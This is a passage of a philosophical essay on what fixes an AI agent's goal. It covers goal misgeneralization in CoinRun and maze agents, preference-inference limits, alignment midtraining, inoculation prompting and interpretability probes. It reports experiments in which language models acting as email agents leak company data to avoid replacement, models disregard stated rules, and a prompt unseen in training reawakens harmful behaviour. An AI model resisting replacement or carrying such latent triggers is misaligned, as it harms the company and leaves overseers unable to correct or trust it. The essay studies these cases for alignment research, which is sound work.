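The other option is to interpret everything the agent would do, even in levels that nobody ever builds. This suits the intentional stance better, since its purpose is to predict behaviour in cases we haven't seen. It also makes "move right" the better interpretation as soon as training ends. The content is then settled at the same time on the interpretive view as on the dispositional view, but the interpretive view allows more exceptions, because the goal only has to summarise the agent's dispositions well.

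On either option, two networks that behave alike have the same goal. A network trained only to imitate the CoinRun agent has no goals on Butlin's theory, but on the interpretive view it has the same goal as the agent if the imitation is good enough.

### Agents and devices

To compare interpretations, we need a way to measure how well each one fits. Langosco and colleagues use a method that Orseau and colleagues published in 2018, which compares two explanations of a system's movements. An *agent* pursues some objective, while a *device* just follows a rule about how to react. The method calculates how probable the movements are on each explanation:

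$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\,p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d \in \Pi} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\,p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d).$$

Here $\tau$ is a *trajectory*, the record of what the system did in one episode. $R$ is a reward function, which stands for a possible objective, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all the objectives under consideration. The term $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce $\tau$, and $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior probability of $R$, meaning how likely we thought that objective was before seeing the trajectory. The sum $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is therefore the probability of the trajectory if some agent produced it but we don't know what it was after. In the second formula, $d$ is a device, $\Pi$ is the set of possible devices, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau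 \mid d)$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$ are the corresponding probabilities. If we start out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. They generated four kinds of path with hand-written rules rather than a trained network. They assumed an agent usually moves towards its target but sometimes moves at random, and they averaged over every possible rate of random moves. Their devices could respond only to the type of square directly ahead, such as an empty square or a wall. A smaller number in the middle columns of the table means the path is more probable.

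| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution: shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: random moves, unless the path crosses a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

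The shortest paths are easy to explain as the behaviour of an agent with a target, because we can predict most of the steps once we guess the right target. No target explains the random wandering well.

These probabilities indicate whether a path looks goal-directed, but not which goal it is directed at. The candidate objectives included reaching each accessible square and reaching the goal's current position. In the in-distribution paths, the goal is always on its usual square, so each path is equally probable under "go to that square" and "go to the goal". The method can therefore give a probability near 1 that an agent produced the path without favouring either objective.

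Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments.

### Five runs to the wall

The same kind of calculation shows what it would take to separate the coin from the wall. Suppose these are the only two candidates. After $n$ episodes, the odds in favour of the wall are

$$\frac{P(\text{wall} \mid \tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)}{P(\text{coin} \mid \tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)} = \frac{P(\text{wall})}{P(\text{coin})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(\tau_i \mid \text{wall})}{p(\tau_i \mid \text{coin})}.$$

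The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. Each episode multiplies the odds by how many times more probable the agent's path is if it wants the wall than if it wants the coin.

If every path the agent could take in the training levels earns the same return (total reward) under both objectives, each episode multiplies the odds between them by 1. Odds that start even therefore stay even after any number of levels.

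Now suppose that a shifted level has just two paths, one to the coin and one to the wall. A path earns a return of 1 under the objective it achieves and 0 under the other. With the common assumption that the probability of a path is proportional to $\exp(\text{return})$, an agent that wants the wall takes the path to it with probability

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.73,$$

while an agent that wants the coin takes that path with probability 0.27. Each run to the wall therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the wall by $e$, or about 2.7. Five such runs multiply them by $e^5$, or about 148. Someone who began at even odds would now be more than 99% confident that the goal was the wall.

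The prior still matters. If we had initially thought the coin a thousand times as likely as the wall, it would still be about seven times as likely after five runs, but the wall would be slightly more likely after seven.

The size of the returns also matters, because it reflects how reliably we expect the agent to get what it wants. With returns of 10 and 0, a single run to the wall multiplies the odds by about 22,000. With returns of 1 and 0, we allow that even an agent that wants the coin will go to the wall about a quarter of the time.

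Someone who thinks the agent had a determinate goal before the shift will treat the five runs as evidence about that goal. On the interpretive view, the runs are part of the pattern of behaviour that makes "wall" the better interpretation.

### Predicting from training alone

Bellot and colleagues work out how far engineers can use a system's past behaviour to predict what it will do in a new situation. They assume that the system has a model of the world and chooses whatever the model predicts will bring it the most utility. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

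In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients' blood pressure also affects the outcome. The engineers want to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at one level. The table shows the chance of a good outcome under each of two models the AI might have.

| Model | A in training | B in training | A with the other drug | B with the other drug |
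|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models also make the same predictions about how often each outcome occurs with each level of blood pressure in training, so even unlimited training data wouldn't show which one the AI has. With the other drug, though, the AI would choose B if it has the first model and A if it has the second.

Past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the advantage the AI expects from choosing B over A with the other drug must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. Observing the AI in more environments can narrow this range. But if the AI knows only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

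In these calculations, the engineers know what the AI is trying to maximise. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a proxy, its own measure of health. If the AI counts a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when the medical test does, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the engineers know nothing about how the proxy relates to the test, they cannot narrow the range at all.

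These results are about evidence. The AI may already be disposed to choose one of the treatments for the new patients, and the engineers could find out which by testing it on simulated patients. Their ignorance of its choice doesn't show that there is no fact about its goal.

### Knowing everything the agent would do

Even if the engineers could test the system in every possible situation, they might not be able to work out its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer the person's preferences. The observer tries to explain the person's policy, $\pi$, with a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into actions. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$.

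The problem with this view is that any reward function can fit the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. In CoinRun, the behaviour fits an agent that wants to go right and is good at it. It also fits an agent that wants to avoid going right but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. A third possible agent wants only to press whichever keys it does press, and always succeeds. A fourth wants nothing, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

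Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. We can turn a program for the sensible pair into one for the self-defeating pair by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back. We can get the agent that wants to press its own keys by using the sensible pair to work out which key it will press, and then rewarding it for pressing that key. Both changes add little to the length of the program.

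The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could be invented that gives the sensible pair an artificially short name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming to prove it, that sensible explanations of *human* behaviour are more complex than the silly ones, because they have to describe all our biases. This may not be true of the CoinRun agent, whose behaviour is much simpler. But the silly explanations can still be as simple as the sensible one, in which case we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

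Armstrong and Mindermann write as if the person has a true reward function that the observer can't recover, which makes this another result about evidence. But it also bears on whether there is a fact to recover. If behaviour and simplicity are all that determine a goal, the observer isn't missing anything. On that view, if the explanations are equally simple and fit the behaviour equally well, there is no fact about whether the agent wants to go right or wants to avoid going right.

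Few people would accept that, so the interpretive view needs something more to choose between explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want, and conclude that we share *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The intentional stance makes one such assumption, that the system is more or less rational. This rules out an agent that always defeats its own purposes, but not the agent that wants to press exactly the keys it presses, since that agent is perfectly rational. To exclude it, we could require a goal to be reachable in more than one way. That requirement is sensible, but we didn't get it from the agent's behaviour.

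### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a system fits the framework a researcher uses to describe it, not a property the system has independently of that framework. Several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

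Part of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is about *granularity*, or how detailed the description of a goal should be. A mouse running through a maze to some cheese may want that piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. We can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition to its description. Rajcic and Søgaard think it is very hard to say which of these goals a system is pursuing unless we have already defined them precisely.

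The same problem arises in CoinRun, where the agent's goal in training could have been the coin or, more specifically, a coin next to a wall. Adding any condition that was always met in training doesn't change the odds, and neither does replacing the coin with the wall.

Some behaviour also falls between the available descriptions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields for protection, but only apples earned a reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so the agent could do well whether it always preferred shields or preferred them only when monsters were present. In tests lasting 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. It collected more shields than an agent trained on long episodes, but fewer than it would have if it had always preferred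 them to apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum. It seems partly up to us whether to call this one intermediate goal or two competing goals.

The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that some interpretations still predict better than others. If one person says that the CoinRun agent wants the coin and another says that it wants to move right, we can put the coin halfway along and see who predicts the agent's path better. Our choice of framework may affect how finely we describe the agent's goal, just as the choice between reasonable ways of scoring weather forecasts affects which of two good forecasters comes out ahead. But a forecaster who confidently predicts rain on every dry day will do badly however we score the forecasts, and likewise no sensible framework makes "it wants the coin, and is good at getting it" a good prediction of what the agent does.

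This reply works whenever two descriptions of a goal imply different behaviour in some situation. If they imply the same behaviour in every possible situation, someone who holds the interpretive view can say that they describe the same goal in different words. Goals are still fairly objective on this view, though less so than most people expect when they ask what a system really wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard might not object to much of this. They accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful, and they recommend observing AI systems in realistic simulations without assuming that the systems have goals inside them. Simulations that include cases where the interpretations imply different behaviour would also help us choose between those interpretations.

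The harder problem for engineers is thinking of the right cases to test. "Get to the end of the level" and "get to the end of the level unless the background is purple" are equally good interpretations of an agent that has never seen a purple background. There may be an objective fact about what the agent would do if it saw one, but nobody will test for it unless it occurs to them that the background might matter.

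## Does training really leave the choice between goals open?

All four views assume that training fits more than one goal. This is true of the CoinRun levels, where the reward never depended on whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. But networks trained on the same examples can behave differently because of their design or what they had already learned, and both of these are in place before anyone moves the coin.

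The claim that training leaves the choice between goals open can describe three different situations. Training may contain no examples where the goals would lead to different behaviour. It may contain a few, but the network learns little from them. Or it may contain none, but something else about training reliably favours one goal.

### When a few distinguishing cases aren't enough

A single level with the coin placed halfway may not determine which goal the agent learns. An agent that runs past the coin gets no reward on that level, but training adjusts the weights a little at a time over a huge number of episodes, so a rare failure has little effect on the total.

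The number of such levels needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels made a large difference, and that higher proportions helped further. In their maze game, where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese, the proxy was harder to remove. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and enlarged that region from size 1 to size 16. This made the corner an imperfect guide, but the agent kept using location until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. Perhaps it had learned to go to the upper right and look for cheese there, which would work well in all of those mazes.

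The agent that hoarded shields in the monster game is a similar case. Shah and colleagues point out that its training contained the information needed to tell the intended goal from the proxy, because it was rewarded for apples and never for shields. But its short episodes were almost never free of monsters, so it lost very little reward by always preferring shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did encounter stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

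These cases are easier for the historical view than the original CoinRun experiment. Fodor's objection about the learning period relied on a case that never came up in training. Once some training levels have halfway coins, the program's response to them is part of the actual history, and it pushes the weights away from running right. If the agent still runs right afterwards, supporters of the historical view have better grounds for calling that a mistake. A dispositionalist will conclude instead that a network can receive correct feedback against a proxy and still end up pursuing it.

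### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out when this can happen. They call a level *$C$-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal under the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended objective. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, such levels have probability $\alpha$ in training and a higher probability $\beta$ in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying shifts are those with $\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1.

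Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Their first theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, this policy could be optimal for the proxy in deployment but fall short on the intended objective by more than $\beta C$.

To see why, take a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, and it can lose at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most

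$$(1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon.$$

In deployment, the same policy can lose more than $C$ in a fraction $\beta$ of the levels. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a training run that gets within 1% of the best possible return might have produced an agent that completely ignores the intended objective. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Whether it happens depends on which near-best policies training tends to find, which the theorem doesn't model.

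The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose is to train on the levels where the agent does worst. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the gap between its return and the best possible return there:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training looks for a policy with a high average return over a fixed mixture of levels $\Lambda$. *Minimax expected regret* looks instead for a policy whose regret stays low even if an adversary chooses the mixture:

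$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda).$$

If an agent ignored coins, the adversary would choose levels with coins in awkward places, and the agent would have to learn to go to them. By the second theorem, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best by this standard is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mixture there.

That guarantee is for ideal training. In experiments on three small maze games, the researchers varied the proportion of levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, a mouse went to the corner where the cheese usually was, instead of to the cheese, until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. When the proxy was a dish that usually had the cheese on it, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough for the mouse to go to the cheese. Clearly,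 no fixed number of counterexamples rules out a proxy.

The regret-based methods store and replay the levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the highest possible return. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best method also edited its stored levels and calculated the highest possible return exactly, and it worked at every proportion above zero in all three games. But a program can rarely calculate that return exactly. In a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the highest return from experience. Methods that only replay levels also can't use a distinguishing level that never turns up. When edits could create one, the editing method worked even if the original levels included none.

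All this assumes that the program gives the right reward in the unusual levels, so the engineers still have to decide which reward is right there. In the Twin Earth version of CoinRun, the two laboratories' programs give different rewards only in levels that never appear. An adversary that could create such levels would find them in both laboratories, and training on them would teach one agent to stop at halfway coins and the other to run past them. The networks would then differ, and an externalist would not need outside facts to explain why their goals differed.

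### What decides when the examples don't

If no training level distinguishes two goals, the examples can't favour either, so something else must determine how the agent behaves in a new level. Shah and colleagues name two possibilities. One is chance, such as the random initial weights. The other is *inductive bias*, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

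The maze agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time is an example of inductive bias. It had been trained to find a yellow line placed at random in each maze, so colour and shape predicted the reward equally well and location did not help. If chance decided between colour and shape, we would expect agents trained from different random starts to differ, but Langosco and colleagues found consistent behaviour across several starts. This suggests that their networks had a bias toward colour before training.

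Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons why a network may learn a proxy instead of the intended objective. The proxy may depend on features that are simpler for that kind of network to learn. It may also be *denser*, meaning that the network makes progress towards it more often than it receives the final reward. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Going right in CoinRun probably has both advantages, since the agent can move right at every step but touches a coin only once per level.

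Inductive bias causes a network to turn out one way rather than another. It resembles Lewis's naturalness, which also breaks ties, but naturalness is supposed to make one of several equally well-fitting interpretations correct. Inductive bias may favour a goal that no philosopher would call natural, such as one that depends on the texture of the background.

The maze result also fits awkwardly into the historical view. Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* depends on which property caused the reward. The program presumably checked whether the agent had reached the object, so neither colour nor shape affected the reward. The agent's preference for yellow came from the network and the training method. This is no problem on Neander's theory, since content depends on what the state responds to, and that was mostly colour. On Millikan's theory, content depends on what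 had to be there for past behaviour to succeed. That was the object itself, which was both yellow and a line, so the history doesn't seem to determine whether the agent is wrong to go for a gem.

The designers' intentions are no clearer. Langosco and colleagues say this is goal misgeneralization *if* the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems. If the designers had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same network would have generalized correctly.

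### The same cheese, different values

The same kind of ambiguity can affect language models. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that they had tried to train Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Each training example was reasonable on its own, but training on them together made the model ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

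A language model is trained in stages, and an earlier stage can affect what it learns from the examples in a later one. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In *fine-tuning*, it learns from examples of how an assistant should reply. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between the two. They trained models to predict the text of synthetic documents about a "Model Spec", a description of how the model should behave and why.

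To test whether this stage could settle an ambiguity, they fine-tuned models on chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable, easy-to-get things, a liking for American things, or just a taste for those cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another by attachment to America. They trained one Llama 3.1-8B model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese chats.

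Each model expressed the matching value on subjects that the chats had not covered. The first consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The pattern held over four training runs with different random seeds. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the values less, so the effect seems to have come from the documents and the chats together.

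Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. A model acting as a company's email agent finds out that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by, for instance, leaking company data. The fine-tuning consisted only of short conversations, none of them like this scenario. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions. "With reasoning" means that the fine-tuning examples included written-out reasoning about the spec.

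| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The advantage may disappear with extensive fine-tuning. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with reasoning caught up as the researchers increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, and both methods came close to zero.

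The order of the training stages may also matter. One reader of *Model Spec Midtraining* worried that a model that already identifies as an assistant might take the documents as a sign of what people want it to display, and play along. The reply was that in the cheese experiment the documents came before any chat training, so the model had not yet learned that it was Llama. The email experiment, however, used models that had already been through chat training.

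### How firmly earlier documents decide

If the documents really settle what the cheese preferences are about, they should make a bigger difference to a model that goes on to learn those preferences than to one that doesn't. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this on six models. For a value such as liking American things, they calculated

$$\big[T_{\text{docs, cheese}} - T_{\text{cheese}}\big] - \big[T_{\text{docs}} - T_{\text{neither}}\big],$$

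where $T$ is how strongly the model expresses the value after the training named in the subscript. The first bracket is the effect of the documents on a model that also learns the cheese preferences, and the second is their effect on one that doesn't. A positive result means that the combination adds something.

Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model showed the effect for America but not for affordability, and a Mistral model showed the reverse. In three models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese chats than with them. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the original data and did only one training run for each condition, so the results aren't a decisive failure to replicate. But they suggest another possible reading of the cheese experiment, in which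 a model picks up pro-American views directly from the documents and has them alongside a taste for cream cheese, with neither explaining the other.

Baines and colleagues' main experiment uses an invented world in which a model assigns trading runs to ships' crews. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives priority to crews that have had less work and never mentions price. Another describes dispatchers who maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a 110-billion-parameter model, GLM-4.5-Air, on one set or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. They tested it on assignments in which the two led to different choices. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the motive in the other set of documents.

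| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% of examples against the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Follows the charter 90% of the time | 13% |
| Profit | Maximises profit 92% of the time | 46% |

When the examples did not distinguish between the goals, the documents almost completely determined which one the model learned. But a small number of distinguishing examples was enough to outweigh 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents and the other half of their training mixture. In the mazes, by contrast, an agent could ignore distinguishing levels even when they made up far more than 2% of the total. Part of the explanation may be that the dispatch model was copying correct answers, so each conflicting example showed it directly what to do, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to come across the better action itself.

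Baines and colleagues also tested how far a learned rule extends. The charter has seven clauses that can decide between crews, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples required the model to follow five of them. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19% of the time otherwise. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. So although every example favoured the charter, it was unclear whether the model had learned to follow the whole charter or only the five clauses covered by the examples.

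The training method also matters. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34% with training on copied answers, but by only 8% when the researchers instead used reinforcement learning on a model that replied without reasoning first. Models that reasoned first often discussed the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word, but then hired the cheapest crew. It isn't clear whether they had forgotten some of the rules or were disregarding them.

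In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had already reported fading effects in a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on 230,000 documents about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

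On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were small. In most of the chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and on one test the copy trained on bad examples did better. When the model acted as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehaviour may make alignment more salient to a model, whether or not the AI in them misbehaves.

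This doesn't contradict the cheese experiment, because OpenAI's documents were mostly fictional scenarios, not explanations of a spec, and no ambiguous fine-tuning followed for them to interpret. OpenAI's result does suggest that later training can remove the effect of earlier documents. Google DeepMind's project on Gemini 3 Flash was closer to Li and colleagues' method. Documents describing Gemini's good traits improved its results on most of the safety tests, while fine-tuning on chats improved its results on all of them. The researchers spent weeks without getting positive results from the documents. Their early models could list the traits before reliably showing them in conversation.

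### An instruction that changes the lesson

The same fine-tuning examples can also teach different things depending on the instruction that accompanies them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to short mathematics questions, all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions. The researchers then put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out at test time. The model then replied in English, though still often in capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, the model later replied in Spanish with almost no capitals.

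Tan and colleagues think this happens because the instruction leaves less for training to change. Training penalises a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct output. Suppose a model would reply in Spanish with probability 0.01 if given no instruction. The penalty for its choice of language is then about 4.6, and training changes the weights to make Spanish more likely everywhere. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.99, the penalty is only about 0.01, so training hardly changes the weights.

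In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers taught a model to write in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Prompts that relied on such associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned the associations. So earlier training affects how the model interprets the instruction, and the instruction affects what the model learns next.

Another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) used the method on a case much like CoinRun. The researchers trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposes an answer to an arithmetic problem, always a correct one, and the model praises the user and agrees. These examples fit both "agree when the user is right" and "always agree". After normal training, the model tended to agree with wrong answers too. Stating in the training examples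 that the user was correct usually reduced this tendency.

The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction generally works better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. Instructions on unrelated subjects did much worse. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work that attributes part of the effect to having any fixed instruction in training. It also cites evidence that the method gives only partial protection when models learn to cheat in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has nonetheless used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

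An inoculated model may also keep the unwanted disposition but show it only under certain conditions. Training a model to write insecure code can make it harmful in other ways, such as expressing hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues largely prevented this by telling the model during training that it was malicious and evil. But the prompt "You write insecure code", which they had never used in training, could still bring out the wider harmful behaviour at test time. They have no explanation for this.

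### What each view can make of these results

Proponents of the indeterminacy view can't infer from ambiguous examples that a network's goal is indeterminate, because the examples are only part of what shapes it. The two cheese models had the same fine-tuning, but they already differed in how they would answer questions about trains or paintings. Since earlier events made this much difference, there is also less reason to look to later events for a goal's content, as temporal externalists do.

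Supporters of indeterminacy can still argue that training leaves finer distinctions open. The affordability documents favoured cheap, easily available things over expensive, scarce ones. They may not settle what the model would prefer if something cheap were hard to find, and the model's inductive bias might not produce a consistent preference either.

A historical externalist can count the documents as part of the model's history, which gives the two cheese models different pasts and so perhaps different goals. But the externalist also has to say how much each part of the past counts, which is harder. The dispatch model's history contains millions of words in favour of the charter and 164 examples against it. If the parts count by volume, its goal should be to follow the charter. If they count by their effect on the model, the 164 examples outweigh the rest, but then the weights after training,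 rather than the history, seem to determine the goal.

Theories based on selection face a further problem, because training on documents selects for predicting text. Such training may strengthen a preference for cheap things, but not because the preference led to anything cheap. On Butlin's theory, a system has goals only if its learning was sensitive to what its outputs bring about. Learning from the documents and the cheese chats wasn't, so it seems to follow that neither cheese model has a goal about affordability or America, however consistently it answers.

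For a dispositionalist, documents, inductive bias and accompanying instructions all matter in the same way, by affecting the final weights. This view easily accommodates the experiments and explains why identical examples can produce different goals. But the inoculated models bring back the problem of standard conditions. A model that is harmless by default and harmful after "You write insecure code" has both dispositions. To say which one reveals its goal, we need to say which prompt is normal, and the company that deploys the model chooses its default prompt.

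An interpreter can describe how the model's dispositions fit together instead of choosing between the goals. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the crew favored by the charter cost than the cheapest crew. After purely ambiguous fine-tuning, the model trained on the charter documents kept to the charter even as the extra cost rose. After fine-tuning with the 2% of conflicting examples, it followed the charter less as the extra cost rose. "It wants to follow the charter" is a good summary of the first model. The second is easier to predict if we treat it as trading the charter off against money, a goal that neither set of documents described.

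## Can an interpretability label say which goal a network has?

Besides studying training records and behaviour, a researcher can look for a network's goal inside the network. Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does by its internal workings, often by giving a pattern of activations a label such as "tracks the cheese". But even a well-supported label may not identify the network's goal. Suppose a researcher finds a state in the CoinRun network and labels it "coin" before anyone has moved a coin. The label "end wall" may fit everything the state does in training equally well. Even if "coin" is the right label, it may describe something the network represents but doesn't pursue.

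### Probes and interventions

Some labels rest on correlation. Researchers may look at the activations for many inputs and notice that one group becomes active wherever there is a coin. Or they may train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to recover a fact about the input from the network's activations. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations that screen $x$ produces, a simple probe uses the weights $w$ and $b$ that minimise

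$$\sum_i \ell\big(w\cdot h(x_i)+b,\; y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the coin is on screen $x_i$ and 0 if it isn't, and $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers.

Suppose the coin and the end wall always come into view together in training. A researcher looking for a wall state would give every screen the same $y_i$ as a researcher looking for a coin state. Their sums are equal for every $w$ and $b$, so they end up with the same probe. Even if the probe is right every time, they couldn't use more training screens to decide whether to label it "coin" or "wall".

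Other labels rest on intervention, in which researchers change a state and watch what the network does. Unlike a probe, this can show that the network uses the state. But suppose a state in the CoinRun network marks a place on the screen, and when researchers edit it to mark a high platform, the agent jumps there. Researchers could describe the agent as taking either the coin or the end of the level to be on the platform, and the jump would fit both descriptions.

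To choose between the two labels, the researchers need a case where the coin and the wall are in different places. They could run the network on a level with the coin halfway along and see which place the state marks, then copy the state into another level and see where the agent goes. If the network had separate states for coins and walls, changing only one of them would also help, but the researchers couldn't tell which was which from a probe fitted on training levels.

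*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar objection by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to iterative null space projection. This method removes from the activations whatever a simple probe could use to detect a property, so that researchers can see how the network behaves without that information. Harding argues that the method can't separate the content researchers have in mind from confounding content. In CoinRun, erasing everything that predicts the coin in training would also erase everything that predicts the wall.

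Probes and interventions work better together when the examples are varied. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses other researchers' work on a network they trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes could read from its activations whether a given square held a black tile. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. Othello games produce a huge variety of positions, so few other facts about the board always go along with the colour of one tile. The CoinRun levels lacked this variety in the one respect that matters for the agent's goal.

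### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed attempt to find a misgeneralized goal inside a network, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied one of the cheese-seeking agents trained by Langosco and colleagues, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 region of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

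About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that works like a coarse map of the screen. When the researchers moved the cheese around a maze, the active area moved with it in 11 of the channels.

The researchers then tested this label by running the network on one maze with the activations in the 11 channels replaced by those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved. They measured the effect at the *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action there in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they were the same.

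The label is roughly right, though given the 11%, the channels also seem to carry a little information about other things. A figure as low as 40% is consistent with the channels tracking the cheese, because a new cheese location often calls for the same next step, and the network has other ways of finding cheese.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing one activation out of 32,768. They set a single point on the map in channel 55 to a large positive value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked for each square, they used the average probability per step of going straight there:

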